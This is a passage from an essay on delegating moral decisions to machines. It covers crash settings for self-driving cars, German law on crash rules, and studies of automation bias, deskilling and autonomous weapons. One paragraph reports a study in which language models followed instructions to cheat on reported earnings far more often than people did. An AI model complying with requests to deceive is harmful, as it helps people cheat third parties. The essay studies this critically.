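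They also propose a knob that turns smoothly, because real crashes involve probabilities. The passenger gives her own life a weight *x* between 0 and 1 and a stranger's life the weight 1 − *x*. Let *p* be the chance that swerving kills her and *q* the chance that going straight kills the stranger. The car swerves if *xp* is less than (1 − *x*)*q*. In their example, she sets *x* at 0.6, valuing her life at one and a half times a stranger's. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.9, swerving scores 0.30 and going straight scores 0.36, so the car swerves. If *q* is only 0.7, going straight scores 0.28, so the car goes straight, although an impartial car (*x* = 0.5) would still swerve.

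Under the same formula, selfishness quickly becomes extreme. If going straight is certain to kill the stranger, a passenger who values her life at 1.5 times his will accept up to a 67% risk of death to avoid him. At 19 times, she will accept about 5%, and at 99 times, about 1%. Contissa and colleagues point out that at 99 times, the car would kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 2% risk, even though swerving would most likely have killed nobody. They doubt that the law should allow this and leave the limit to legislators and courts. They expect insurers to charge selfish passengers more, and they would hold a manufacturer liable for offering an illegal setting.

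The knob would have helped the passenger who agreed to take her sister's baby along, if she had remembered to change the setting before leaving. But if the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, and its passenger is safe either way, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths. Contissa and colleagues argue that a rule chosen in advance can't rely on the difference between killing and letting die, which might excuse a driver who failed to swerve. Keeling's example of the skidding motorcyclist suggests that many people would disagree, so even a car with a knob would sometimes follow a principle they reject.

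### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that people would be better off without a choice of personal settings, because such settings would lead to a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does what is best for himself and everyone ends up worse off. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, classes their argument as contractualist, because it is based on the rule people would agree to for their own benefit.

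In this example, Anna and Ben each ride in a self-driving car that can either minimise total harm or protect its own rider. The table gives invented figures for each rider's risk of death per million trips.

| | Ben's car minimises harm | Ben's car protects Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's car minimises harm** | Anna 2, Ben 2 | Anna 5, Ben 1 |
| **Anna's car protects Anna** | Anna 1, Ben 5 | Anna 4, Ben 4 |

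If Ben's car minimises harm, Anna can cut her risk from 2 deaths per million trips to 1 by choosing protection. If Ben's car protects him, she can cut it from 5 to 4. So she should choose protection whatever Ben does, and so should he. They both end up with a risk of 4, when they could have had 2 if both cars minimised harm. Each switch to protection lowers the risk of the rider who makes it by 1 and raises the other rider's by 3.

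A promise to choose the setting that is safer for both wouldn't help, because each would still gain by breaking it, and neither can see how the other's car is set. Carmakers might agree on a common standard, but each would be tempted to sell extra protection. A law that required every car to minimise harm would remove the temptation. Anna could support that law for purely selfish reasons, because the choice it would take away was making her less safe.

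The argument depends on its figures, though, and these hold only if Anna and Ben are alike. Suppose Anna always travels alone and most other cars carry families. Cars that minimise harm will tend to sacrifice her for the larger group, and her risk under the law might be 4.5 instead of 2. She would then be safer if every car protected its own riders. Riders bargaining for their own safety also have no reason to consider somebody who goes everywhere on foot. Nyholm reports an objection of this kind from Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White, who say the argument leaves out how far different people are involved in creating the risk.

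Nyholm himself objects that self-interest is the wrong basis for the rule. After a death, people will want to know what moral principle justified it, and telling the family that the rule improved everyone's odds would be a weak answer. This seems a little unfair to Gogoll and Müller, since a rule that halves everyone's risk also treats people well. But that can't fully justify the rule if the risk falls on people who were never part of the agreement.

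*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics settings, whether personal or mandatory. That would spare passengers a rule labelled as ethical, but which way the car went at the tunnel would still depend on how somebody had built it.

Nyholm suggests there may be room for limited choice, with general boundaries for every car and riders free to be more altruistic within them. This fits the earlier point from medical ethics about the tunnel. It also avoids the prisoner's dilemma, because a rider who is alone in the car and accepts more risk for herself makes nobody else less safe.

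### What people said they wanted

The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and his colleagues found much the same conflict in online surveys they ran in 2015 and published in *Science* in 2016. According to a summary by Contissa and colleagues, participants were comfortable with cars that minimise deaths and wanted other people to use them. For themselves, they preferred a car that would protect its passengers. Most also seemed to disapprove of a regulation that would force harm-minimising cars on everyone.

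Nyholm calls these attitudes inconsistent or paradoxical, and he is right that they can't support a moral rule, since not everybody can be the exception. But they aren't irrational. In the table, Anna does best when her car protects her and Ben's minimises harm, which is what the participants said they wanted. Their dislike of regulation is harder to explain this way, because the law would give Anna a risk of 2 instead of 4. Perhaps they didn't think through what would happen if everyone bought protection, or they objected to the compulsion itself.

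Nyholm also objects that hardly any participants had experience of self-driving cars, so their attitudes might change, and that the researchers recorded preferences without asking for reasons. Later studies only partly addressed these objections. Anja Faulhaber and colleagues tested people in a driving simulator and concluded that utilitarianism largely described their decisions. The Moral Machine experiment also found that most people would save the larger group. But it asked people what the car should do, not which car they would buy, so it didn't test the conflict that Bonnefon and colleagues had found.

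If people refuse to ride in harm-minimising cars, imposing the rule could lead to more deaths. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people who drive themselves face a risk of 10 per million trips. If half the population keeps driving because it distrusts the compulsory rule, the average risk is at least 6, since the other half faces a risk of 2 at best. If every car protected its own rider and everyone used one, the average would be 4. Nyholm similarly argues that utilitarians might recommend protective cars if these drew enough people away from driving.

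### The German rules

Germany has had to turn these arguments into law. Its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving concluded in 2017 that nobody can program a choice between one human life and another so that it is beyond ethical question. The commission prohibited distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and offsetting victims against one another. It thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but added that people involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who aren't.

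That last rule seems to forbid the knob's egoistic setting at the tunnel, assuming the passenger helps create the risk by travelling and the child on foot doesn't. Yet the commission also held that nobody may be obliged to sacrifice themselves for others. If the car must hit either the child or the wall, it is hard to see how it could satisfy both principles.

The German parliament adopted only some of the commission's rules when it passed a law on autonomous driving in 2021. The law amended the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909), which now requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that aims to prevent and reduce harm and puts human life above everything else. If the system can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The Act doesn't include the commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another,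 or any duty to save the larger number.

Under a 2022 decree that filled one gap in the law, a car that can protect its occupants only by endangering other people must not treat those people's safety as less important. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule", after the company's remark in Paris about putting occupants first. European Union rules from the same year contain almost the same requirement.

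The decree rules out the car that the passenger's employer makes her use, at least if it is driverless and on German roads. It doesn't obviously rule out a car that lets a lone passenger put other people's safety before her own. But if a car must hit either three people or one, neither the Act nor the decree specifies which, so whoever builds the car still decides.

The crash rule has not changed since. A government bill of January 2026, the *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2026), proposed recognising European approvals for driverless cars but did not propose changing the crash rule. The Bundestag passed the bill on 26 March, according to the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2026). After a further amendment on 12 May, the Act contains both the new approval route and the old crash rule. So far the rule has probably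 governed few ordinary journeys. The industry association Bitkom complained in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that Germany's move from trials to regular service had stalled.

The Act gives passengers one power, to deactivate the driving system at any time, and the car must then stop in as safe a place as possible. This protects someone who no longer wants to be in the car, but it would not help her at the tunnel, where the car can't stop in time.

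### A duty to give up the wheel

A passenger who dislikes every available crash rule can, for now, drive herself. But Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue in *When human beings are like drunk robots* that once fully autonomous cars pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do, there will be a compelling case that human driving is morally impermissible. Few people would let a robot drive if it were as dangerous as a drunk driver, and the title suggests that letting a sober person drive might be just as hard to defend when a safe enough machine is available.

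The argument is strongest when applied to the total risk from all drivers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an ordinary driver has a 0.4% chance of killing somebody else during her lifetime, and that an automated car would cut this to 0.1%. The extra 0.3 percentage points may seem to her a small risk to take for decades of driving. In a country with 50 million drivers, that difference amounts to 150,000 deaths over their lifetimes.

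North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* sets stricter conditions. People would have to use autonomous vehicles only if doing so greatly reduced a serious risk that others hadn't agreed to bear, no considerably better or fairer alternative existed, and it didn't burden them excessively. According to the essay, the case is strongest for high-risk drivers, such as people who drink or have certain medical conditions. These people may also gain freedom. Someone whose illness stops her from driving, and who lives where there are no buses, could go out without asking a neighbour for a lift.

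The philosopher Matthew Crawford defends driving in *Why We Drive*. The Spectator's *Could self-driving cars threaten our humanity?* describes his target as "safetyism", the belief that people have a moral duty to remove risk from life. Crawford holds that people thrive when they face risk, and that they give up part of themselves when they trade it for safety and convenience. On this view, passengers in self-driving cars lose agency mainly because they no longer make the routine judgments of driving, such as how to take a bend or whether to enter a gap in traffic, and not because they give up rare choices between lives.

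The appeal to risk is a weak reply to Sparrow and Howard, because they are concerned with third parties. A climber can defend danger as part of what makes climbing worthwhile because he bears most of it, but a driver also endangers the cyclist beside her. Crawford's argument makes a good case for driving on race tracks and perhaps on empty roads, but a poor one for driving past a school.

The argument from agency is stronger, because driving requires more than obeying rules. In a City, University of London survey cited in the North Dakota essay, 91% of respondents said that being considerate to other road users mattered as much as following the formal rules, and 77% said drivers sometimes have to use common sense instead of just following the highway code. A ban on human driving would remove many small chances to use that kind of judgement. They have some value, but it is hard to believe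 they would be worth 150,000 lives.

The German commission took a middle position. It said that introducing automated driving might be ethically required if it prevented harm, but that forcing people by law to use fully automated systems, or making those systems practically inescapable, is "ethically questionable" if it means submitting to technological imperatives. German law permits their use but doesn't require it. This caution allows avoidable harm if the machines are much safer, but Sparrow and Howard's comparison leaves out a reason for it. A drunk can drive as he likes once he is sober, whereas a ban on human driving would stop even sober people from ever driving again and make them accept whatever crash rule the cars contained.

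### A company's rule and a parliament's

If people must ride in cars that follow someone else's rule, it matters whose rule it is. In *How Self-Driving Car Policy Will Determine Life, Death and Everything In-Between*, the law professor Brett Frischmann imagines propane tanks falling from a truck ahead of a self-driving car and lists seven ways the car might respond. For example, it could let its passenger die, choose at random, or save whoever had paid the most for a new kind of insurance. He insists that no amount of data can settle which response is right, because people have to choose and build their values into the software.

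A company answers mainly to its customers. If customers prefer cars that put passengers first, as Bonnefon's participants did, Contissa and colleagues expect the market to push manufacturers towards building them. Pedestrians have no such influence because they aren't buying the cars. A company may also keep its rule about whom to protect secret or, as Mercedes did, deny having one.

A legislature has to state its rule in public, and pedestrians can vote. It can also consider the combined risk of many trips, which no single rider sees. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* discusses the *moral proxy problem*, the question of whom a machine acts for. A car that acts for its rider deals with her risk on one trip, while a regulator may control how a great many cars behave. At that scale, a slight change in a setting works like a change in the speed limit.

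That makes a legislature the better author of the rules, though people who lose the vote still live under rules someone else chose. Consulting people more often may help. France's National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (2022) recommended a public consultation before anyone authorises automated vehicles to operate in an area. But that consultation would cover whether to allow the cars, not whom they should hit, and parliaments may prefer to avoid the second subject. The German Act doesn't say how a car should choose between hitting three people and hitting one, which leaves private companies to decide a public question.

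### Making a rule one's own

A setting isn't the rider's own just because she could have picked it. Suppose a carmaker ships every car with its knob turned to egoistic and nine owners in ten never touch it. Those owners could have changed the setting, but for most of them the rule would be the company's choice. As with Ulysses at the mast, the rule is the rider's own only if she knows what it will do, has her own reasons for it and can undo it later.

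The last of Frischmann's seven options would match the car to the rider's values. She would take a morality test when she bought the car, and the software would use her answers to predict what she would have chosen. This resembles predicting what an unconscious patient would want, and it has the same flaw if nobody shows her the result. She might answer forty questions sincerely without realising that the software would combine her answers into a rule valuing her life at five times a stranger's. Seeing that figure and keeping it would make the rule her own choice more than the prediction alone would.

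A rule can also become her own even if somebody else wrote it. If she reads the Mercedes rule, thinks it right and would have voted for it, she is no less autonomous than a driver who stops at red lights because she sees the point of them. She objected to her employer's car because she thought the setting was wrong and had no way to refuse it, not just because an engineer had chosen it.

None of this helps the child at the tunnel, whose life also depends on the rule but who has no knob to turn. Her parents can at least argue and vote about a public rule before it is applied to her, but they can't do that with a setting a stranger chose in a car they have never seen.

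## Whether delegating changes the people who delegate

The passenger in the example let her car judge every risk for ten years, then chose badly when she had twenty seconds to decide on the long descent. Theories of free will can't settle whether delegating makes real people worse at choosing. Researchers would have to test whether people who have delegated decisions choose worse once the machine is gone. Few experiments do that. Most record how people behave while they are handing a decision over, usually for small sums of money. But someone can behave worse when a machine is available without having become worse at choosing.

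### Air conditioning and dice

People sometimes behave better when they act through a machine. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) reports five experiments, with 1,225 volunteers, comparing people who programmed a self-driving car in advance with people who made the same decisions as they went along. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, which had 96 participants. In a computer simulation, each participant's car stopped ten times, and each time the participant chose whether to have the air conditioning on, which was comfortable but wasted energy. Participants were in groups of four, and the choice was set up as a prisoner's dilemma in which turning the air conditioning off was the cooperative option. The people who programmed their cars beforehand turned it off significantly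 more often, regardless of how selfish they considered themselves.

The other four experiments, which Carne describes in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, suggest that programming increased cooperation because it made the immediate reward less prominent in people's minds. The effect persisted when participants could reprogram the car during the game, and it also appeared in an abstract game without cars. Jonathan Gratch said in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) that the team had expected the opposite, because earlier work suggested that people who act through human intermediaries show less concern for others. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also reports more cooperation when people programmed a vehicle in advance.

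These results support the passenger who set her crash rule the evening before, but they concern air conditioning, where nobody's safety was at stake. There is less evidence about decisions that put lives at risk. *Autonomous Vehicles Enabled by the Integration of IoT, Edge Intelligence, 5G*, a review, mentions a study in which people programming a car were more willing to endanger its occupants than people driving a simulator. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), de Melo and colleagues asked people to program a car that would either hit five pedestrians or swerve into a tunnel wall. Most chose the wall, but in an experiment with 276 participants, fewer chose it as the risk to the driver rose. The deaths were imaginary, and because everyone programmed the car, the experiment can't show whether they would have chosen differently while driving.

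*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that delegating made people behave worse. In the first study, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it. Among those who used a machine, one group wrote a rule for each number, such as reporting a 2 as a 2. A second group chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine on. A third turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

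Of the participants who reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. The figure was about 75% for those who wrote rules, 50% for those who chose training examples and 15% for those who used the dial. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, which may exaggerate the drop, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported totals instead. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

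The two sets of experiments probably had different results because the temptations differed. The wish for cool air arises when the car stops, so it has less influence on someone planning the trip, whereas a cash bonus is just as attractive beforehand. Participants in the car experiments also had to specify whether the air conditioning should be on or off, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lying to the machine. Köbis and colleagues think this lets people cheat without seeing themselves as dishonest.

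That second explanation can't be complete. A rule to report a six whatever the die shows is as explicit as a lie, yet people who wrote rules were still less honest than people who reported their own rolls. Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected this difference. Perhaps writing one dishonest rule feels less bad than telling ten separate lies.

The ethical knob for self-driving cars is also a dial. If the result holds when lives are at stake instead of cents, a passenger might turn the knob towards "egoistic" more readily than she would write an instruction for the car to kill a pedestrian to spare her a 2% risk. Similarly, a commander who tells a weapon to maximise enemy losses can avoid thinking about cases he would have to face if he listed every permitted target.

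The dial made cheating easier, but it didn't turn honest people into dishonest ones. The researchers assigned participants to the groups at random, so those who cheated with it were presumably no worse in character than those who reported their own rolls. They had also used it for only a few minutes.

Machines in a chain of command replace people who might refuse an order, and Köbis and colleagues also measured how often each refuses to cheat. In two further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. One study used the dice again, and the other let people under-report earnings that were subject to a 35% tax for the Red Cross. People told to cheat as much as possible complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The models complied about 60% to 95% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all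 four that the researchers tested, and even those four refused more often when explicitly forbidden to cheat. The stakes were trivial, but researchers could count the refusals, which they cannot do in war. The result supports Leveringhaus's point that a human intermediary may say no.

### Who gets the blame

Danaher hoped that machines could spare people the guilt of tragic choices. Whether they can depends partly on how others judge people who delegate. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested this with 149 participants at a German university. Everyone solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's payment. The agent was another person for about half of them, and for the rest it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose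 payment was at stake could raise or lower the chooser's earnings by up to €4, depending on whether the chooser had delegated and how it turned out.

Delegating made no significant difference when things went well. When they went badly, people who had relied on a machine received €1.30 on average, compared with €0.85 for people who had relied on themselves. When the agent was a person, the averages were €0.83 and €0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to machines but not to other people.

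The evidence for that contrast is weak. The 44-cent difference for machines only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.041), and finding one significant difference and one insignificant one doesn't show that the two differ. Even people who failed on their own received a reward on average, so the experiment measured generosity as much as blame. Participants also didn't seem to exploit the effect, since 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to a person, a difference that could also be due to chance. Feier and colleagues want others to replicate the result in different settings.

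They write about people ridding themselves of guilt but didn't measure how guilty anyone felt. In an earlier experiment they cite, by Strobel and Kirchkamp, participants who shared a decision about dividing money with a machine felt about as guilty and responsible as those who shared it with people. Köbis and colleagues asked about moral emotions in all four of their studies and found no clear pattern. So there is little evidence yet that handing a decision to a machine makes people feel less guilty, even when only money is at stake.

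When somebody dies, the person may get more of the blame than the machine. Awad (2020) asked people to assign blame in imaginary cases where a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one of them had made an error, participants blamed that one more. If both had, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for an accident they may have had little power to prevent.

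These findings are compatible with those of Feier and colleagues, because the driver had made a mistake and the person who delegated a puzzle had not. An officer who launches a drone and walks away might therefore receive little blame, while one who stays to supervise and misses an error might take most of it. That would give people a reason to avoid supervising.

### The feeling of control

Psychologists call the feeling of making things happen through one's own actions the *sense of agency*. They can measure it by asking people how much control they felt, but people may give the answer they think they should. It can also be measured indirectly. When someone deliberately presses a key and a tone follows a moment later, the gap seems shorter to her than it would if something else had moved her finger. Researchers call this *intentional binding*, and they treat a shorter estimate as a sign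 of a stronger sense of agency. If the real gap is 500 milliseconds, and someone estimates 350 when she chose to press the key but 450 when she was instructed to, she seems to have felt less responsible for the tone when following the instruction.

Bruno Berberian and colleagues used this method in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012). Volunteers supervised a simulated aircraft under several autopilot settings. The more the autopilot did, the longer the gap between their action and its result seemed, and the less control they reported. This suggests that automation weakens people's feeling of control while they use it, but the sample was small and nobody was in danger.

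Emilie Caspar and colleagues studied orders rather than automation in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016). Volunteers took turns harming each other for a small payment, either by taking their partner's money or by giving their partner a painful electric shock. Sometimes they chose freely whether to do it, and sometimes an experimenter told them what to do. Under orders, the gap between their key press and the tone that followed seemed longer to them, and their brains responded less strongly to the tone. Because some of the harm was real pain, the study comes closer to war than a game played for cents does, but it is still far from killing.

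A weaker feeling of control is not a loss of free will, because people can have the feeling without the control, and vice versa. Someone who presses the "close door" button in a lift may feel that she has shut the doors even if the button isn't connected to anything. A driver who brakes out of habit while thinking about dinner may hardly feel in control, but she still has guidance control. Caspar's volunteers could have refused to obey. The method also can't show how responsible an engineer feels for a crash that happens three years after she wrote the rule, because it works only when the gap between an action and its result is very short.

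Feeling less in control might still affect what people do. An officer who feels that the drone is acting by itself may be slower to call it off. To test this, researchers would need to give people a reason to intervene and see whether those who felt less in control were less likely to do so.

### Approving without judging

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without properly judging it. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for CNIL, begins with the case of SCHUFA, a German company that gave banks a score for each customer's creditworthiness. A bank employee then formally decided whether to grant the loan, but in practice employees always followed the score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the scoring itself counted as an automated decision.

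Barot also reviews experiments on medical decisions. In one, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked psychiatric clinicians to choose treatments for fictitious patients, sometimes with a recommendation from software. Overall, the clinicians did almost equally well with or without the recommendation, and in both cases they did worse than the software alone. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians who saw it did worse than those who decided without one. A person assigned to catch a machine's errors may therefore miss them.

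That needn't mean people defer to machines in particular. In another 2021 study, Gaube and colleagues gave doctors diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either a person or an AI, though people had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label, but bad advice led to worse diagnoses whatever its label. Barot suggests this may be because the doctors saw the advice before forming their own view.

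People can also distrust machines too much. In forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer human forecasts, even though the human forecasts had up to twice the error rate. An officer who has seen a drone misidentify a truck might later overrule it when it correctly detects children nearby. Whether people trust machines too much or too little, they fail to judge the output on its merits, and Barot notes that this is often because they can't. A judge can't evaluate a score of 73, for example, unless she can reconstruct how the software arrived at it.

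Working conditions strongly affect how closely people follow a machine. According to Barot, people follow it more closely when they have little time, are inexperienced, or fear the consequences of departing from its advice. An officer with 45 seconds per target is very poorly placed to judge independently. People judge more independently if they form an opinion before seeing the machine's. Practice can help too. Mozannar and colleagues (2022) showed people examples of when an AI system was and wasn't reliable, and afterwards they were better at deciding when to rely on it.

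All of this is relevant to the demand for meaningful human control, but it offers little evidence on whether people's judgement declines over time. The one result about familiarity points against a decline. In the psychiatric study, clinicians who knew such systems better were less likely to follow the recommendation. But they were also less likely to follow it when it was right, and clinicians who seek out new software may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

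### After the machine is switched off

*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, 2023) reports an experiment in which 300 people, paired online, drove small robotic cars by remote control in a game where pairs did better if one driver gave way. Without assistance, pairs could learn to take turns. When the cars steered around each other automatically, pairs did not learn to do this, even after the researchers turned the automatic steering off. Automatic braking, by contrast, made drivers more willing to give way. Shirado suggests that the effect depends on whether a system supports people's choices or replaces them.

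This is a small example of what the claim about decline predicts, since the effect continued after the machine was gone. But drivers who never had to work out whose turn it was had no habit to lose. They had missed a chance to develop a shared norm, and might have developed one with more time. The experiment was also a laboratory game in which nobody's life was at stake.

Clearer evidence that a skill can fade comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible adenomas on the screen. It compared 795 colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before the AI arrived with 648 they did without AI in the three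 months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

If a loss of skill caused the whole difference, about 60 more patients in every 1,000 would leave with an undetected growth whenever the AI was unavailable. This is the only study considered here in which real people's lives could depend on the result. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, or to examination with or without AI. The later patients might have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors might have been busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have been paying less attention because they had come to expect a prompt, in which case a few weeks without AI might have restored their performance.

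Finding an adenoma is also a different task from deciding what to do about it. A doctor can overlook a growth without any change in her values. The study therefore supports the German commission's warning about practical skills such as driving and surgery more directly than it supports any claim about moral agency.

### Moral skills

The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the idea to ethics in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Factory machinery made many craftsmen's skills unnecessary, and later workers never acquired them. Vallor argues that people could lose moral judgement in the same way, which she calls *moral deskilling*. Following Aristotle, she holds that people aren't born with practical wisdom and can't get it from a book. They learn to see what a situation calls for by acting in many situations and seeing the results. If machines take over enough of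 these decisions, people may not get the practice they need to become good. One of her main examples is the use of autonomous weapons in place of soldiers who have to judge when force is right. She doesn't think decline is inevitable, because technology could also help people practise.

How much delegating changes people depends largely on how general moral skill is. A passenger who never drives still has to decide whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth, and if that uses the same ability as judging a risk on the road, she will get plenty of practice. If moral skills are as specific as finding adenomas, practice at honesty won't help her judge risks on the road, and an officer who has always been kind to his children may still be a poor judge of when to spare an enemy. The colonoscopy study doesn't show which is true because it tested only one skill. The clinicians and die-rollers behaved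 differently in different settings, which is some reason to doubt that good conduct depends on one general ability, but their behaviour may have reflected temptation and time pressure more than skill.

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, argue that autonomous weapons would weaken moral restraint among the people who use them. Heller and others attribute cruelty in war mainly to anger and fear, which machines lack. Renic and Schwarz reply that some of the worst killing has been cold and methodical. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 identified three processes that weaken people's inhibitions against violence. *Authorization* makes people feel that someone higher up has already made the decision. *Routinization* divides the work into small tasks, so they have few occasions to ask whether it is right. *Dehumanization* makes the victims seem not to count,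 and in Kelman's view it also damages the perpetrators, who stop acting on their own values.

Renic and Schwarz expect all of this to happen with autonomous weapons. An operator who doesn't understand how the software chose a target may treat the software as an authority, much as the bank employees treated SCHUFA's score. Designers, programmers and commanders each handle one part of the process, and they see the target as a pattern in data. Renic and Schwarz cite the American war in Vietnam as a precedent, because commanders there measured progress by counting enemy dead. Wayne Smith, a medic who served there, said that this rewarded killing and ruined the soldiers' values. They also cite the American drone programme, which at first targeted a few confirmed terrorist leaders and went on to kill many people of little importance. Barack Obama later said that the machinery had become too easy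 to use, and that he had to impose reforms to remind people that it wasn't target practice.

The history shows that organisations can wear down restraint, but it is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because people did the killing in every case. Renic and Schwarz accept that the problem is older than the technology and claim only that the technology makes it worse. The drone programme is also evidence against a general loss of conscience. Renic and Schwarz note that dehumanization there occurred mainly among policymakers, while many accounts describe the strain on the crews who watched their targets. Obama could still see that something had gone wrong, and he acted on it.

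Autonomous weapons might even protect some people's moral character. If killing often hardens soldiers, an army that handed most of it to machines would harden fewer of them. Cappuccio and colleagues, whom Renic and Schwarz criticise, argue that such weapons could also spare soldiers moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. But that distress can also lead a soldier to refuse the next order or a veteran to speak out, so without it an army might lose one of the ways it learns that it has done wrong.

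Fourneret and Yvert worry less about killing than about algorithms gradually setting the standard for what people ought to do. They describe three ways this can happen. An algorithm learns whatever is most common in its data and presents it as normal. Its recommendations influence what people do, and what they do becomes data for later recommendations. And once an algorithm predicts better than any expert, relying on it alone can seem like the only reasonable choice. They argue that deciding means acting in doubt and risking error, so people who stop deciding also stop learning from their mistakes.

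The third of these has the most support. The loan officers did stop departing from the score, and Barot agrees that people find it risky to overrule a machine when others will hold them responsible for the result, as with the Belgian judge. But Dietvorst's participants abandoned an algorithm that was more accurate than people, so people don't automatically defer to better predictions. Fourneret and Yvert offer no data, and their prediction that later generations will serve without regret can't be checked yet. They also accept that algorithms could strengthen people's judgement, for example by giving anyone with a search engine the means to question an expert.

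If they are right about later generations, comparing people with their earlier selves won't reveal the loss. The 19 Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas before the AI arrived, so they had a skill to lose. A trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire it, and her results would show no decline. Researchers would have to compare doctors who trained with AI to doctors who trained without it, and test both groups working without AI. Hospitals could do this for adenomas, because a second examination can show what the first one missed. An army would find it much harder to test soldiers' mercy this way, because it keeps no record of the shots they decided not to fire.
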